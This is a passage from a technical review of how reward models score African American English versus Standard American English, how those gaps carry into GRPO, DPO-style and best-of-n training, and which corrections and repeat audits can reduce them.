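A model can be calibrated for AAE conversations as a whole while predicting the wrong preference rate for most of them. Suppose people prefer the higher-scored response 92 percent of the time in formal AAE conversations and 68 percent of the time in casual ones. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that predicts 80 percent for all of them is calibrated overall but off by 12 points in each group. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within every group on a list, and the groups can overlap. The list might include AAE prompts, casual conversations, medical questions and raters over 60.

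Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give a real example from a different task, predicting whether a language model's answers are correct. Among computer-security answers with predictions between 70 and 80 percent, the average prediction was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent of the answers were correct. But only 50.0 percent were correct when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest.

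The usual algorithm searches all combinations of group and predicted probability for the one that contributes most to the squared error. It replaces the predictions in that combination with the observed rate and repeats until every group's error is within a set limit.

The definition of calibration that Fedorova and colleagues use allows larger errors for smaller groups, which matters in an audit of a minority dialect. A group's average squared calibration error must be no more than α / μ, where α is a chosen constant and μ is the group's share of the data. With α at 0.001, a group that makes up half the data can have a typical error of about 4.5 points, while a group that makes up 2 percent can have one of about 22 points. A version of the measure in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also allows larger errors for smaller groups, because it weights each group's error by the group's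 size. An auditor should instead set the same limit for every group and collect enough data to test it.

Multicalibration also protects only groups specified in advance. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that it may miss others, and proposes searching for them in a model's internal representations of its inputs. For dialect, such a search might reveal that errors concentrate in texts with a particular spelling or grammatical feature.

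The corrected probabilities may not be usable as rewards. Suppose that, after correction, the algorithm predicts that people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 0.6. No set of three scores can produce those predictions, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. Fedorova and colleagues don't use their corrected predictions in training. They use them only to decide how to present an answer, for instance with a warning.

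## What unequal scores do to a model trained on them

A gap in scores affects users only through how developers use the scores. Depending on the training method, the same gap can cancel out, shift the policy slightly, or almost entirely remove a dialect from the policy's answers. The effect is simple to calculate for each method, but few experiments have checked these calculations on real models.

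### What GRPO cancels and what it keeps

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes their scores:

standardized score = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, a good and a weak answer in each of two dialects, and the reward model subtracts 0.5 points from any response in African American English (AAE).

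| Response | Score without the penalty | Standardized | Score with the penalty | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, SAE | 2.0 | +1.00 | 2.0 | +1.34 |
| Weak, SAE | 1.0 | −1.00 | 1.0 | −0.45 |
| Good, AAE | 2.0 | +1.00 | 1.5 | +0.45 |
| Weak, AAE | 1.0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −1.34 |

Adding 3 points to all four scores would raise the mean by 3 and leave the standardized columns unchanged. The penalty on the AAE responses does not cancel, because it applies to only two of the four. Training still encourages the good AAE answer, but only a third as strongly as the good SAE answer with the same content. It also discourages the weak SAE answer less than it should.

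If the penalty exceeds the difference in quality, training pushes the policy toward the worse answer because it is in the standard dialect. With a penalty of 1.5 points, the weak SAE answer gets +0.28 and the good AAE answer gets −0.28.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a small penalty. If 16 responses are equally good and only one is in AAE, that response's standardized score is about −3.9 whether the penalty is 0.1 points or 1 point. Real responses vary in quality, which weakens the effect. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the AAE response's standardized score by only about 0.1.

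GRPO only compares responses that the policy generates. If a policy answers in AAE 1 percent of the time, about 15 percent of groups of 16 will contain at least one AAE response (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The penalty on AAE has no effect in the other 85 percent.

These rules limit what a cross-prompt audit can predict about training. Yang concludes that reward models give no consistent signal for closing the dialect gaps that language models acquire in pretraining. But Yang's audit scored one correct answer per problem and changed only the question. If the question's dialect shifts the scores of all answers equally, GRPO gets no signal from it. An audit would need to score at least two answers per question to test whether the dialect shifts some scores more than others.

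### How far a penalty can move the policy

How far the policy moves also depends on the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. In the form that Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, use for one of their methods, the policy earns

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ). Dividing the probability of an AAE response by that of its SAE version gives the odds:

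π(y_AAE | x) / π(y_SAE | x) = [ π_ref(y_AAE | x) / π_ref(y_SAE | x) ] × exp( [ r(x, y_AAE) − r(x, y_SAE) ] / β ).

Any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels here too. A penalty of 0.5 points on the AAE version multiplies its odds by exp(−0.5/β), so the result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | AAE share, starting from 50% | AAE share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
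| 1 | 0.61 | 38% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 27% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

Readers can therefore infer little about the trained policy from a half-point gap unless the audit also reports β and the scale of the scores.

Removing the penalty would not make the dialect common if the reference model rarely used it. If the reference model answers in AAE 1 percent of the time, the policy would too. Raising that to 50 percent would require a bonus of β × ln 99 for AAE responses, or about 0.46 points at a β of 0.1.

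The formula also shows when poor calibration matters. In the invented example from the calibration check, the reward model scored the better AAE answer 1.39 points above the other, but people's choices supported a gap of only 0.75. If the two answers started out equally likely and β were 0.5, the best policy would give the better answer 94 percent of the time with the 1.39-point gap and 82 percent with the 0.75-point gap. GRPO's standardization would remove this difference if correcting the calibration shrank every score for that prompt by the same factor.

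All these figures describe where training would end if it ran to its optimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and GRPO applies its drift penalty to standardized scores, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

In best-of-n sampling, if all candidates are equally good, even a tiny penalty on AAE means the system picks an AAE response only when no candidate is in SAE. When quality varies, some AAE responses win despite the penalty. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model deducts 0.5 points for AAE. With one candidate in each dialect, the AAE response wins 36 percent of the time. With eight in each, an AAE response wins about 28 percent of the time, because a larger group usually contains an excellent SAE response. If developers then train on the winners, the policy learns the same preference for SAE.

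### Training runs with race and gender

Demir and colleagues ran the best test of whether a reward model's group preferences carry over to a policy trained on it. In a Skywork reward model, they measured a racial bonus that shifted the relative scores of the two groups' responses by about 0.18 points when the prompt changed. Under the formula above, that shift would multiply the relative odds of those responses by about six at a β of 0.1.

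To start with a policy that ignored race and gender, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using rewards from Skywork, on prompt pairs labeled as cases where race or gender should make no difference. They repeated the training with a different quarter of the data held out for testing each time.

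Answers to separate prompts that mention nobody earned higher rewards as training went on. The researchers treat this as a gain in helpfulness, although the score came from the same reward model that they trained against. Differences between groups grew at the same time on three of their measures:

- **Yes-or-no decisions.** DiscrimEval asks a model to decide matters such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers used 70 scenarios, changed only the race or gender of the person described, and compared the log odds of "yes". The gap between groups grew well beyond its starting level.
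- **Questions that call for equal treatment.** Accuracy fell on these items from the Difference Awareness benchmark.
- **Open-ended answers.** Three language models rated whether an answer's advice, assumed ability and tone would stay the same for another group, and whether it made needless comments about race or gender. Scores fell on all four criteria. Poor answers often combined stereotypes, changes in advice and claims that looked like citations.

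The open-ended ratings are noisy. Each judge saw one answer and had to imagine the version for the other group. The judges gave identical ratings 81 percent of the time, but most ratings were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.26.

Another comparison by Demir and colleagues links the change more closely to the reward model. Under each group's prompt, they scored the answers written for that group and those written for the other group with the gendered or racial words swapped. The two sets of scores were nearly the same before GRPO, but afterwards the answers written for the group in the prompt scored higher. Both sets were scored under the same prompt, so a constant added to every answer to that prompt cannot explain the difference. The policy had learned to write the kind of answer that the reward model scored higher for each group.

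This does not prove that the reward model's bias caused all of the growth. The starting model was even-handed partly because it was unhelpful, and a model that learns to use more of the information in a prompt may also start using race and gender. A second set of runs supports this possibility. When the researchers added prompts whose correct answer depends on the group, the baseline policy became more accurate on questions that call for different treatment and less accurate on those that call for equal treatment. A control run could separate the two explanations by removing the group word from the prompts given to the reward model but not from those given to the policy. If the differences still grew as much, the reward model's response to the group word would not be the cause.

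The results also depended on the test. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the trained policy was more accurate than the starting model and less biased on ambiguous questions. A developer who ran only BBQ would have concluded that training had made the policy fairer.

The experiment covers one reward model, one small policy and two attributes, neither of which is dialect. It does confirm that standardizing scores within each prompt fails to keep a policy from learning the reward model's preference for some responses to that prompt over others.

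### Replies only in SAE

A dialect version of that experiment would train a policy on a reward model with a known penalty on AAE and track how the dialect of its replies changes. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim that a penalty on AAE replies drives a policy toward SAE rests on the derivations above and on indirect evidence. The computing required is not much of an obstacle, since each of Demir and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours on three large GPUs per portion of the data.

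The closest study is *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which followed ten families of open models through supervised fine-tuning on example replies, DPO and, in some cases, reinforcement learning with automatic checks. It used 287 requests, written in SAE and six other varieties, including AAE and British English. One AAE request mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies".

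They measured how much a model's replies changed with the user's variety:

convergence = (difference in dialect features between replies) / (difference in dialect features between requests).

A value of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they do not differ. Phrases copied from the request do not count.

For OLMo-2-7B, an open model, convergence to AAE was only 0.022 before any of these stages and near zero after supervised fine-tuning. No reward model scores responses during that stage, so a penalty in a later stage cannot explain the loss. Convergence to British spelling fell more gradually, from 0.171 to 0.120 after fine-tuning and to 0.058 after DPO. The model could still write AAE. When asked to reply in the user's variety, it used AAE features at 57 percent of the rate in real AAE texts, compared with about 1 percent by default.

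With so few AAE replies left, a penalty would mostly keep the dialect rare. Kou and colleagues could still detect which way DPO pushed by comparing the probabilities of two prepared replies before and after it. Their measure has the same form as the adaptation measure M, with log-probability ratios in place of reward scores:

The difference in differences is the change for the AAE reply minus the change for the SAE reply after an AAE request, minus the same difference after an SAE request.

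It was negative for AAE in nine of the ten families. For OLMo-2-7B it was −0.018 per token, or about −3.6 over a 200-token reply. DPO had made the model less likely to adapt to AAE speakers, even though its visible replies were already in SAE.

Kou and colleagues also report that, in all ten families, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, an informal variety of English spoken in Singapore. This finding is less certain because they chose the test after registering their plan, and the registered analysis gave a clear result in only two families. DPO learns directly from preference labels, so none of these results isolates the effect of a separate reward model.

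Another of their experiments shows that a preference for dialect can change a policy's replies if enough of the training data expresses it. They reran DPO on a smaller OLMo model and added pairs in which the preferred reply was an AAE or Singlish version of the rejected one. Adding 20,000 pairs, 14 percent of the data, had no detectable effect on dialect features missing from those pairs. Adding 60,000, or 33 percent, raised convergence on such features in all four runs, by between 0.023 and 0.090. The model also began to use dialect features with people who wrote in SAE, so a preference learned for one group of users can spread to others.

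*DiaLLM* (2026) trained models with rewards for writing in particular varieties of English, using DPO, GRPO and a related algorithm, GSPO. Human annotators could recognize the output as dialect when training targeted a specific variety. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the method that optimized the dialect reward most aggressively did not produce the text that annotators judged most dialectal. A policy can evidently raise a dialect score without sounding much more like a speaker of the dialect. A policy trained against AAE might similarly drop the features that the reward model detects and keep others. An experiment on a biased reward model should therefore count dialect features and also have speakers of the dialect read the replies.

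### Worse answers for people who write in dialect

A user who writes in AAE and is happy with replies in SAE can still get worse advice if the reward model ranks answers less accurately when the question is in AAE, whatever dialect the answers use. A lower average score for AAE would not cause this.

Suppose the reward model picks the better of two answers 80 percent of the time after an SAE question and 76 percent after an AAE question. With best-of-two sampling, SAE users get the worse answer 20 percent of the time and AAE users 24 percent. Training can make such errors more lasting, and stronger optimization would entrench them. If the worse answer scores one point higher and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies its odds over the better answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

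Mire and colleagues give an example of a mistake a policy could learn. For a question in SAE about where to have a sick dog put down, the reward model OffsetBias scored a sympathetic answer that suggested talking to a vet higher than a refusal to help. After the researchers rewrote the texts in AAE, it scored the refusal higher. A policy trained on many such rankings would become less helpful to AAE speakers, even if it always replied in flawless SAE.

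Older evidence on trained models points to an earlier stage as the main source of unequal performance. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of US, Indian and Nigerian English, and had them guess the secret word. Before any alignment training, the models were about equally poor in every variety, with around 5 percent accuracy for Llama 2 and 8 percent for Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning then helped US speakers most:

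| Model after fine-tuning | Gain, Indian English | Gain, Nigerian English | Gain, US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 points | 20.3 points | 29.3 points |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 points | 27.9 points | 36.3 points |

The accuracy gap between English varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training added little to the gap. It significantly raised accuracy for US English in Zephyr but made no significant difference in Starling, a model trained on a reward model's scores. The models are from 2023, and the study did not include African American English.

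Ryan and colleagues found no sign that Starling's policy had picked up one of its reward model's biases. The reward model gave higher scores to an assistant that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country than to one that claimed to come from the Middle East or Africa. On average, it rated 99.4 percent of other countries below the United States. Few training prompts may have led the policy to write answers that differed in this way, so the gap would have had little effect on training. An auditor who finds a gap should check how often the policy produces both kinds of response before predicting harm.

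A policy might also treat AAE speakers worse because it associates their dialect with bad traits. Barnhart and colleagues tested whether preference training changes these covert associations. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in three ways. ORPO, like DPO, learns directly from preference pairs. RLOO uses a reward model and, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence about a speaker with each of a list of traits:

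association = average of log [ P(trait | AAE text) / P(trait | SAE text) ].

A positive value means the model links the trait more with AAE. The table averages results for matched tweets and unrelated tweets, which need a slightly different formula.

| Model | Unfavourable traits | Neutral traits | Favourable traits | Unfavourable minus favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 | 0.123 |
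| After DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 | 0.235 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own version | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 | 0.181 |

Unfavourable traits became more strongly linked with AAE after all three methods. A value of 0.353 means a trait is about 1.4 times as likely after AAE text, and 0.551 means about 1.7 times. DPO also shifted prestigious jobs toward SAE speakers, from −0.055 to −0.344. Barnhart and colleagues describe the changes overall as marginal because the general pattern across traits stayed the same. They give no margins of error for their averages, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller changes are real.

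In another experiment, a model was trained on 74,806 preference examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated into African American English (AAE). Exposure to the dialect during preference training made the model link traits in general more with AAE, but it did not remove the overall pattern of stereotypes.

The RLOO run comes closest to testing a reward model with a known dialect gap. The main text names OffsetBias as the reward model, though a footnote names ArmoRM. Mire and colleagues had found that OffsetBias scored SAE replies to AAE prompts higher, with an effect size of 0.58. RLOO barely widened the difference between unfavourable and favourable traits, from 0.123 to 0.145. But the run cannot show how a biased reward model affects a policy, because it hardly optimized the reward. The average OffsetBias score of the model's responses fell slightly, from −6.84 to −7.10, and the average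 ArmoRM score rose only from 0.062 to 0.064. The researchers also trained small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights, and they did not track the dialect or quality of replies.

### Conversations lost to a cut-off

Kou et al. and Ryan et al. both found large changes during supervised fine-tuning, before a reward model scores the policy's own responses. A reward model can still influence that stage if developers use it to choose the training examples, but neither study tested for this.

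A cross-prompt gap causes harm when a filter uses a fixed cut-off. Suppose matched conversations in SAE and AAE are equally good, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the AAE scores are half a standard deviation lower. Stricter filters then remove a larger share of the AAE conversations that would have passed in SAE. The last column assumes that dialect conversations make up 0.81 percent of the data before filtering, the share of prompts in OLMo-2-7B's preference data that Kou and colleagues' software flagged as dialect.

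| SAE conversations kept | AAE conversations kept | Dialect share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 9% | 0.37% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.26% |

The true starting share may be lower, because the software tends to flag too many user requests. Even if the share is 0.81 percent, a filter that keeps the top fifth would cut the amount of AAE relative to SAE by more than half. The policy would then have fewer chances to learn what AAE speakers mean, even if the reward model ranked every pair of answers to their questions correctly.

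The loss of AAE conversations could also vary by subject. With gaps like those in Yang's pooled results, a single cut-off score could discard good AAE conversations about programming and keep weaker ones about planning.

Best-of-n selection keeps one response for every prompt, so an AAE speaker's question stays in the data even if the answer kept is in SAE. A developer therefore needs to check for a different gap with each method. With a cut-off, the developer can count how many matched conversations pass in each dialect. With best-of-n, the developer can count how often the selected response is in the user's dialect when the candidates include equally good answers in both.

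## Correcting the disparity and repeating the audit

A developer can respond to a score gap by changing the preference data, the reward model's training or the policy's training. The first two changes affect every later use of the scores, including filters and best-of-n sampling. Changing only the policy's training leaves the scores as they were, so a filter that uses them still has the gap.

### Adding matched pairs to the preference data

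Kumar and colleagues tried the simplest remedy for the self-description prefixes that had shifted their reward models' scores. They added three copies of every labelled pair to the training data, each with a randomly drawn prefix on both answers and the original preference label. The preferred answer therefore began "I am a woman." about as often as the rejected one.

Suppose the better answer leads by d points on its content, and the prefix adds b points. When each answer carries the prefix equally often, the average loss is

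½ [ −log σ(d + b) − log σ(d − b) ].

The loss is lowest when b, the number of points the prefix adds, is zero. When d is 1, the loss is 0.31 if the prefix has no effect and 0.68 if it adds 2 points, so training pushes b towards zero.

The experiment covered one language model, Llama 2 7B. After retraining, prefixes changed its accuracy much less, "woman" and "man" won about equally often, and accuracy on the original data hardly fell. Training with race prefixes also made the model less sensitive to gender prefixes, but training with gender prefixes reduced that sensitivity more.

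The retrained models clearly favoured answers with no prefix, and did so more strongly than before. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a better ability to tell necessary from extraneous information. Another possibility is that the models now score any mention of identity lower, in which case they would treat women and men alike but penalize anyone who states their gender.

A dialect version of this remedy needs two kinds of copies. In the first kind, both answers are in AAE, so any fixed penalty on AAE cancels and the copies can only teach the model to rank AAE answers more accurately against each other. The second kind, which is needed to reduce the penalty, has one answer in AAE and the other in SAE. The better answer is in AAE in half of these copies and in SAE in the other half.

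Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the labels fixed is an assumption. It is riskier for dialect than for prefixes because a faulty rewrite can change which answer is better. Balanced mixed copies also push the same-prompt gap to zero, even if AAE speakers' own preferences would justify a small one. Rewriting only the question avoids both of these problems with rewriting answers, and it targets the case that matters to most AAE speakers, where the question is in AAE and the replies are in SAE.

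The source of the rewrites limits what the model can learn. If every AAE copy came from the VALUE and PhonATe rules, the model might stop penalizing forms like "deh" and "pussen" but still penalize AAE as people actually write it.

### Putting the favoured feature in the worse answer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe the features a reward model seemed to favour. The researchers checked each description by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, to see whether the scores moved as expected. For features unrelated to quality, they had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answers to include them, then fine-tuned the reward model to keep scoring the original preferred answers higher.

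One of the six features He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B was a "polished prestige style", as when "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." The same reward model had one of the strongest preferences for SAE wording in Mire and colleagues' audit. Higher scores for formal prose could explain part of that preference, but He and colleagues did not test dialect.

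They compared their method with fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench measures resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench measures general ability to judge answers.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench before | After ordinary data | After rewritten pairs | JudgeBench before | JudgeBench after rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
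| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |

Training on ordinary data alone produced at least 60 percent of each model's gain on RewardHackBench. Adding dialect pairs calls for the same control, because a smaller dialect gap might come from the extra training in general rather than from the pairs.

The method also needs adjusting before a developer uses it on dialect. When only the rejected answer has the feature, the loss for a pair is −log σ(d − b), where b is the score bonus for the feature and d is the score margin without it. This loss keeps falling as b drops below zero, so training can turn the bonus into a penalty. A penalty on padding does little harm, but pairs that always put the worse answer in SAE could teach the model to favour AAE whatever the user wants. Using equal numbers of pairs with the worse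 answer in SAE and in AAE prevents this.

### Collecting preferences from dialect speakers

Rewritten pairs keep other people's labels, so they cannot show what AAE speakers want. That takes new labels from AAE speakers.

Adding a few such labels to a large dataset may change little, because the majority's preferences dominate pooled data. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, proposes training a model on everyone's data and then fine-tuning a copy on the minority group's data, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss both times. The copy keeps the preferences the groups share and adapts to the minority group's preferences where they differ.

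This requires knowing which group each labeler belongs to. It also creates two reward models, and each adds its own arbitrary constant to its scores for every prompt. Each model's scores can rank responses to a single prompt, but a developer should not pool the scores and apply one cut-off to them.

### Fairness conditions in reward-model training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, keep the preference data and add a condition to the reward model's training. For each labelled pair, let p be the probability that the model assigns to people's choice:

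p = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Each of their three conditions limits how far an average of p can differ between groups.

| Condition | Averages that must be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | p over all of a group's pairs |
| Equalised odds | p over the pairs that the model ranks correctly, and separately over those it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | p within each level of an attribute that is allowed to matter, such as age |

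Training minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty for breaking the chosen condition. The penalty's weight rises while the difference between groups exceeds the limit.

These terms usually mean something else. Ordinary demographic parity ignores which answer is correct, ordinary equalised odds sorts cases by the true answer, and ordinary counterfactual fairness compares the same case with the group changed. The difference matters for dialect, as two invented reward models show:

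| Model and dialect | Pairs ranked correctly | Average p when correct | Average p when wrong | Overall average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, SAE | 90% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Model A, AAE | 70% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Model B, SAE | 90% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Model B, AAE | 70% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Model A satisfies demographic parity and Model B satisfies equalised odds, yet both are 20 points less accurate in AAE. A model can thus meet either condition alone and still have an accuracy gap. Meeting both exactly would rule out such a gap, because p is always above 0.5 for correct rankings and below 0.5 for wrong ones.

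For dialect, the counterfactual condition is the most useful of the three if the allowed attribute is the subject of the conversation, because a gap favouring SAE on programming then cannot cancel one favouring AAE on planning. The condition still compares averages, so it can hide an accuracy gap within a subject. With matched texts, a developer can instead use "counterfactual" in its ordinary sense and require p to be similar for the SAE and AAE versions of each item. None of these conditions limits a preference for SAE wording between two equally good replies, so limiting that preference requires a separate term in the loss.

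A model can also meet a fairness condition by getting worse. Lowering Model B's average for SAE from 0.75 to 0.65 would satisfy demographic parity without helping anyone who writes in AAE. The usual training loss discourages this but does not prevent it, so developers should publish each group's average and accuracy before and after the correction.

### How far fairness carries over to the policy

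Choi and colleagues prove that the trained reward model meets its condition up to a margin of error. Part of that margin shrinks with the square root of the size of the smallest group, so halving that part takes four times as much data from the rarest dialect.

For the policy, they give the bound

Δ(policy) ≤ Δ(reference model) + √(2 × KL),

where Δ is the largest difference between groups and KL measures the policy's average drift from the reference model. A drift of 0.02 lets the difference grow by up to 0.2. At a drift of 0.5 the bound allows a growth of 1, which for a difference between two probabilities is no limit at all. The bound also holds for any reward model, fair or unfair, and the average drift can conceal a much larger drift on prompts in a rare dialect.

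Another theorem states that, for the same β, training on the constrained reward gives a policy at least as fair as training on an ordinary one, apart from the margin of error. The proof assumes that a smaller difference in the reward model always produces a smaller difference in the policy, which is not true in general. Suppose an ordinary reward model ranks every pair correctly, but p is 0.90 in SAE and 0.60 in AAE, so it violates demographic parity by 0.30. If β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the best policy still picks the better answer at least 98 percent of the time in both dialects. Under Model A, which satisfies demographic parity, the best policy would pick the better answer about 90 percent of the time in SAE and 70 percent in AAE.

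The experiments are encouraging but indirect. On census data about employment, training for demographic parity cut the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 and barely changed the equalised-odds gap (0.111 compared with 0.112). The researchers also trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, and used the scores to choose answers on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Bias on ambiguous questions fell in all nine combinations of model and condition. For Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with demographic parity, 10.6 with the counterfactual condition and 13.0 with equalised odds. The model's accuracy on those questions fell by about one point at most.

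The baselines were the original language models, so the results do not separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of ordinary reward training on PRISM. In the main tests, the reward model chose from fixed options or picked the best of ten responses, and none of these tests involved dialect.

### Four ways to change the policy's training

Demir and colleagues changed the training that had made a policy respond differently depending on race and gender, but left the Skywork reward model as it was. Their four methods all use pairs of prompts that should receive the same answer, and each method links the two prompts in a different way.

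Response Matching adds a penalty when the policy's next-word probabilities differ between the two prompts. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as different pronouns.

Reward Symmetrization scores each response under the original prompt and under a copy with the gendered or racial words swapped, then trains on the average of the two scores. This lowers the reward for responses that score well for only one group. It does not penalize the difference itself, so a response with scores of 10 and 2, which average 6, still gets a higher reward than one with two scores of 5.

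Reward Expectation Matching tries to make the average scores under the two prompts equal:

loss = ½ (average score under x − average score under x′)².

In training, this becomes a correction to each response's standardized GRPO score:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores each response under the prompt it answers.
2. For each response, the algorithm averages the scores of the other 15 responses to the same prompt. Leaving the response out prevents it from influencing its own correction.
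3. It subtracts the average score under the other prompt to get the gap between prompts.
4. It adds −α × gap × (the response's score − the average of the other 15), where α sets the strength.

Suppose responses to the "white" prompt average 3 points, those to the "black" prompt average 2, and α is 0.1. A response to the "white" prompt that scores 4 loses 0.1, and one that scores 2 gains 0.1. The signs reverse for the "black" prompt, so a response that scores 3 gains 0.1. The method therefore closes the gap partly by encouraging worse answers for the favoured group. This effect is mild when the gap is small. If scores under each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the correction outweighs the standardized score only when the gap exceeds about 10 points.

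However, that gap compares scores under different prompts, so it includes any arbitrary constant the reward model adds to every score under a given prompt. If a model added 12 points to every answer to one prompt, training would favour worse answers to that prompt, even if both groups had been getting identical advice. Skywork's constant preference was only about 0.24 points, but other reward models could have larger ones.

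Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes the constants by scoring both sets of responses under one prompt. Under the "female" prompt x, it compares the responses written for x with those written for the "male" prompt x′, after the word-swapping program has made them refer to a woman:

gap under x = average r(x, y) − average r(x, swapped y′).

Both averages include c(x), so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves only the difference in how the reward model scores the responses themselves for the same person. The method computes the same gap under x′ and trains to shrink both gaps.

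### What the four methods achieved

Every method slowed the growth of group differences, but none kept the policy as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning. All reached a reward similar to ordinary GRPO's on prompts that mention nobody. The transformed method scored highest when language models judged open-ended answers. Even so, responses written for the group in the prompt scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than swapped responses written for the other group, which corresponds to preference probabilities of 60 to 73 percent.

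Response Matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, one policy trained this way explained why gender doesn't matter. For a female executive, it listed "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion" among her duties and claimed that women have stronger empathy. The next-word probabilities under the two prompts were nearly the same, but small differences accumulated as the answers went on. Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added paragraphs of commentary about the user's group, perhaps because such commentary scores well under both prompts.

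Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 in the transformed method strengthened the correction and narrowed the gap in yes-or-no decisions, but it lowered the reward, the ratings of open-ended answers, and accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment.

Correcting too broadly can also remove differences that users need. Demir and colleagues tested for this by adding prompts whose correct answer depends on the group and applying the correction only to the other pairs. Judges' ratings on the group-dependent prompts stayed near their starting level under the transformed method but fell under ordinary GRPO. However, the transformed method was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as large as it did without correction.

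A dialect version of the transformed method may not need a reliable translator between AAE and SAE for every training response, because current policies answer almost entirely in SAE. Training could compare the answers to an AAE question with the answers to its SAE version, scoring both sets as answers to the AAE question without rewriting them. This would target cases where AAE speakers get worse advice. It would not help if the reward model itself were bad at ranking answers to AAE questions, and it might discourage replies in AAE that a user had asked for.

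### Repeating the audit

Each remedy can improve the measure it was designed for without helping speakers, so the second audit needs texts that were not used in the correction. If rules produced the training pairs, the test pairs should come from people. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduced REAL-AAE, a suitable source that pairs sentences written by AAE speakers with SAE versions. Native speakers validated the data. The sentences have no preference labels, so measuring accuracy would still require conversations that AAE speakers have judged.

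Including human-written texts in the repeat audit also guards against overcorrection. About half the models in Mire and colleagues' audit already favoured AAE on such texts, so a correction aimed at the gap found on rule-made texts could push those models further towards AAE.

The audit should include a dialect that the correction did not use, such as Singaporean English after training on AAE. Kumar and colleagues found partial transfer between race and gender prefixes, which suggests that scores for the unused dialect could improve somewhat. If the gap for that dialect stays the same, the correction is narrow but may still be worth keeping. If the gap grows, the model may have learned to favour AAE features over other departures from SAE.

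Retraining can change the scale of the scores, which makes it misleading to compare raw gaps before and after. Suppose the dialect gap falls from 0.24 to 0.12 points while the average lead of better answers over worse ones falls from 2 points to 1. The gap is still 12 percent of the lead, and GRPO, which standardizes scores, would penalize AAE as much as before. An audit should therefore report the gap alongside that lead. It should report both separately for each task, since Yang found gaps in opposite directions on different tasks.

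Auditors should set a limit in advance on how much overall accuracy may fall, such as one point in any group. The old and new reward models rank the same pairs, so McNemar's test can compare them, with "before" and "after" in place of the two dialects. The comparison should also include a model retrained on the same amount of ordinary data.

The final step tests the trained policy. The developer trains two policies from the same language model, with the same prompts and the same β, using the old reward model for one and the corrected reward model for the other. Both policies then answer matched questions in SAE and AAE. Questions with known answers show whether AAE speakers still get more wrong answers than SAE speakers. Multiple-choice tests can miss differences in open-ended answers, so AAE speakers should compare the two policies' full answers to open-ended questions without knowing which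 policy wrote which. Some prompts should ask for a reply in AAE, to check that the corrected policy can still write one.
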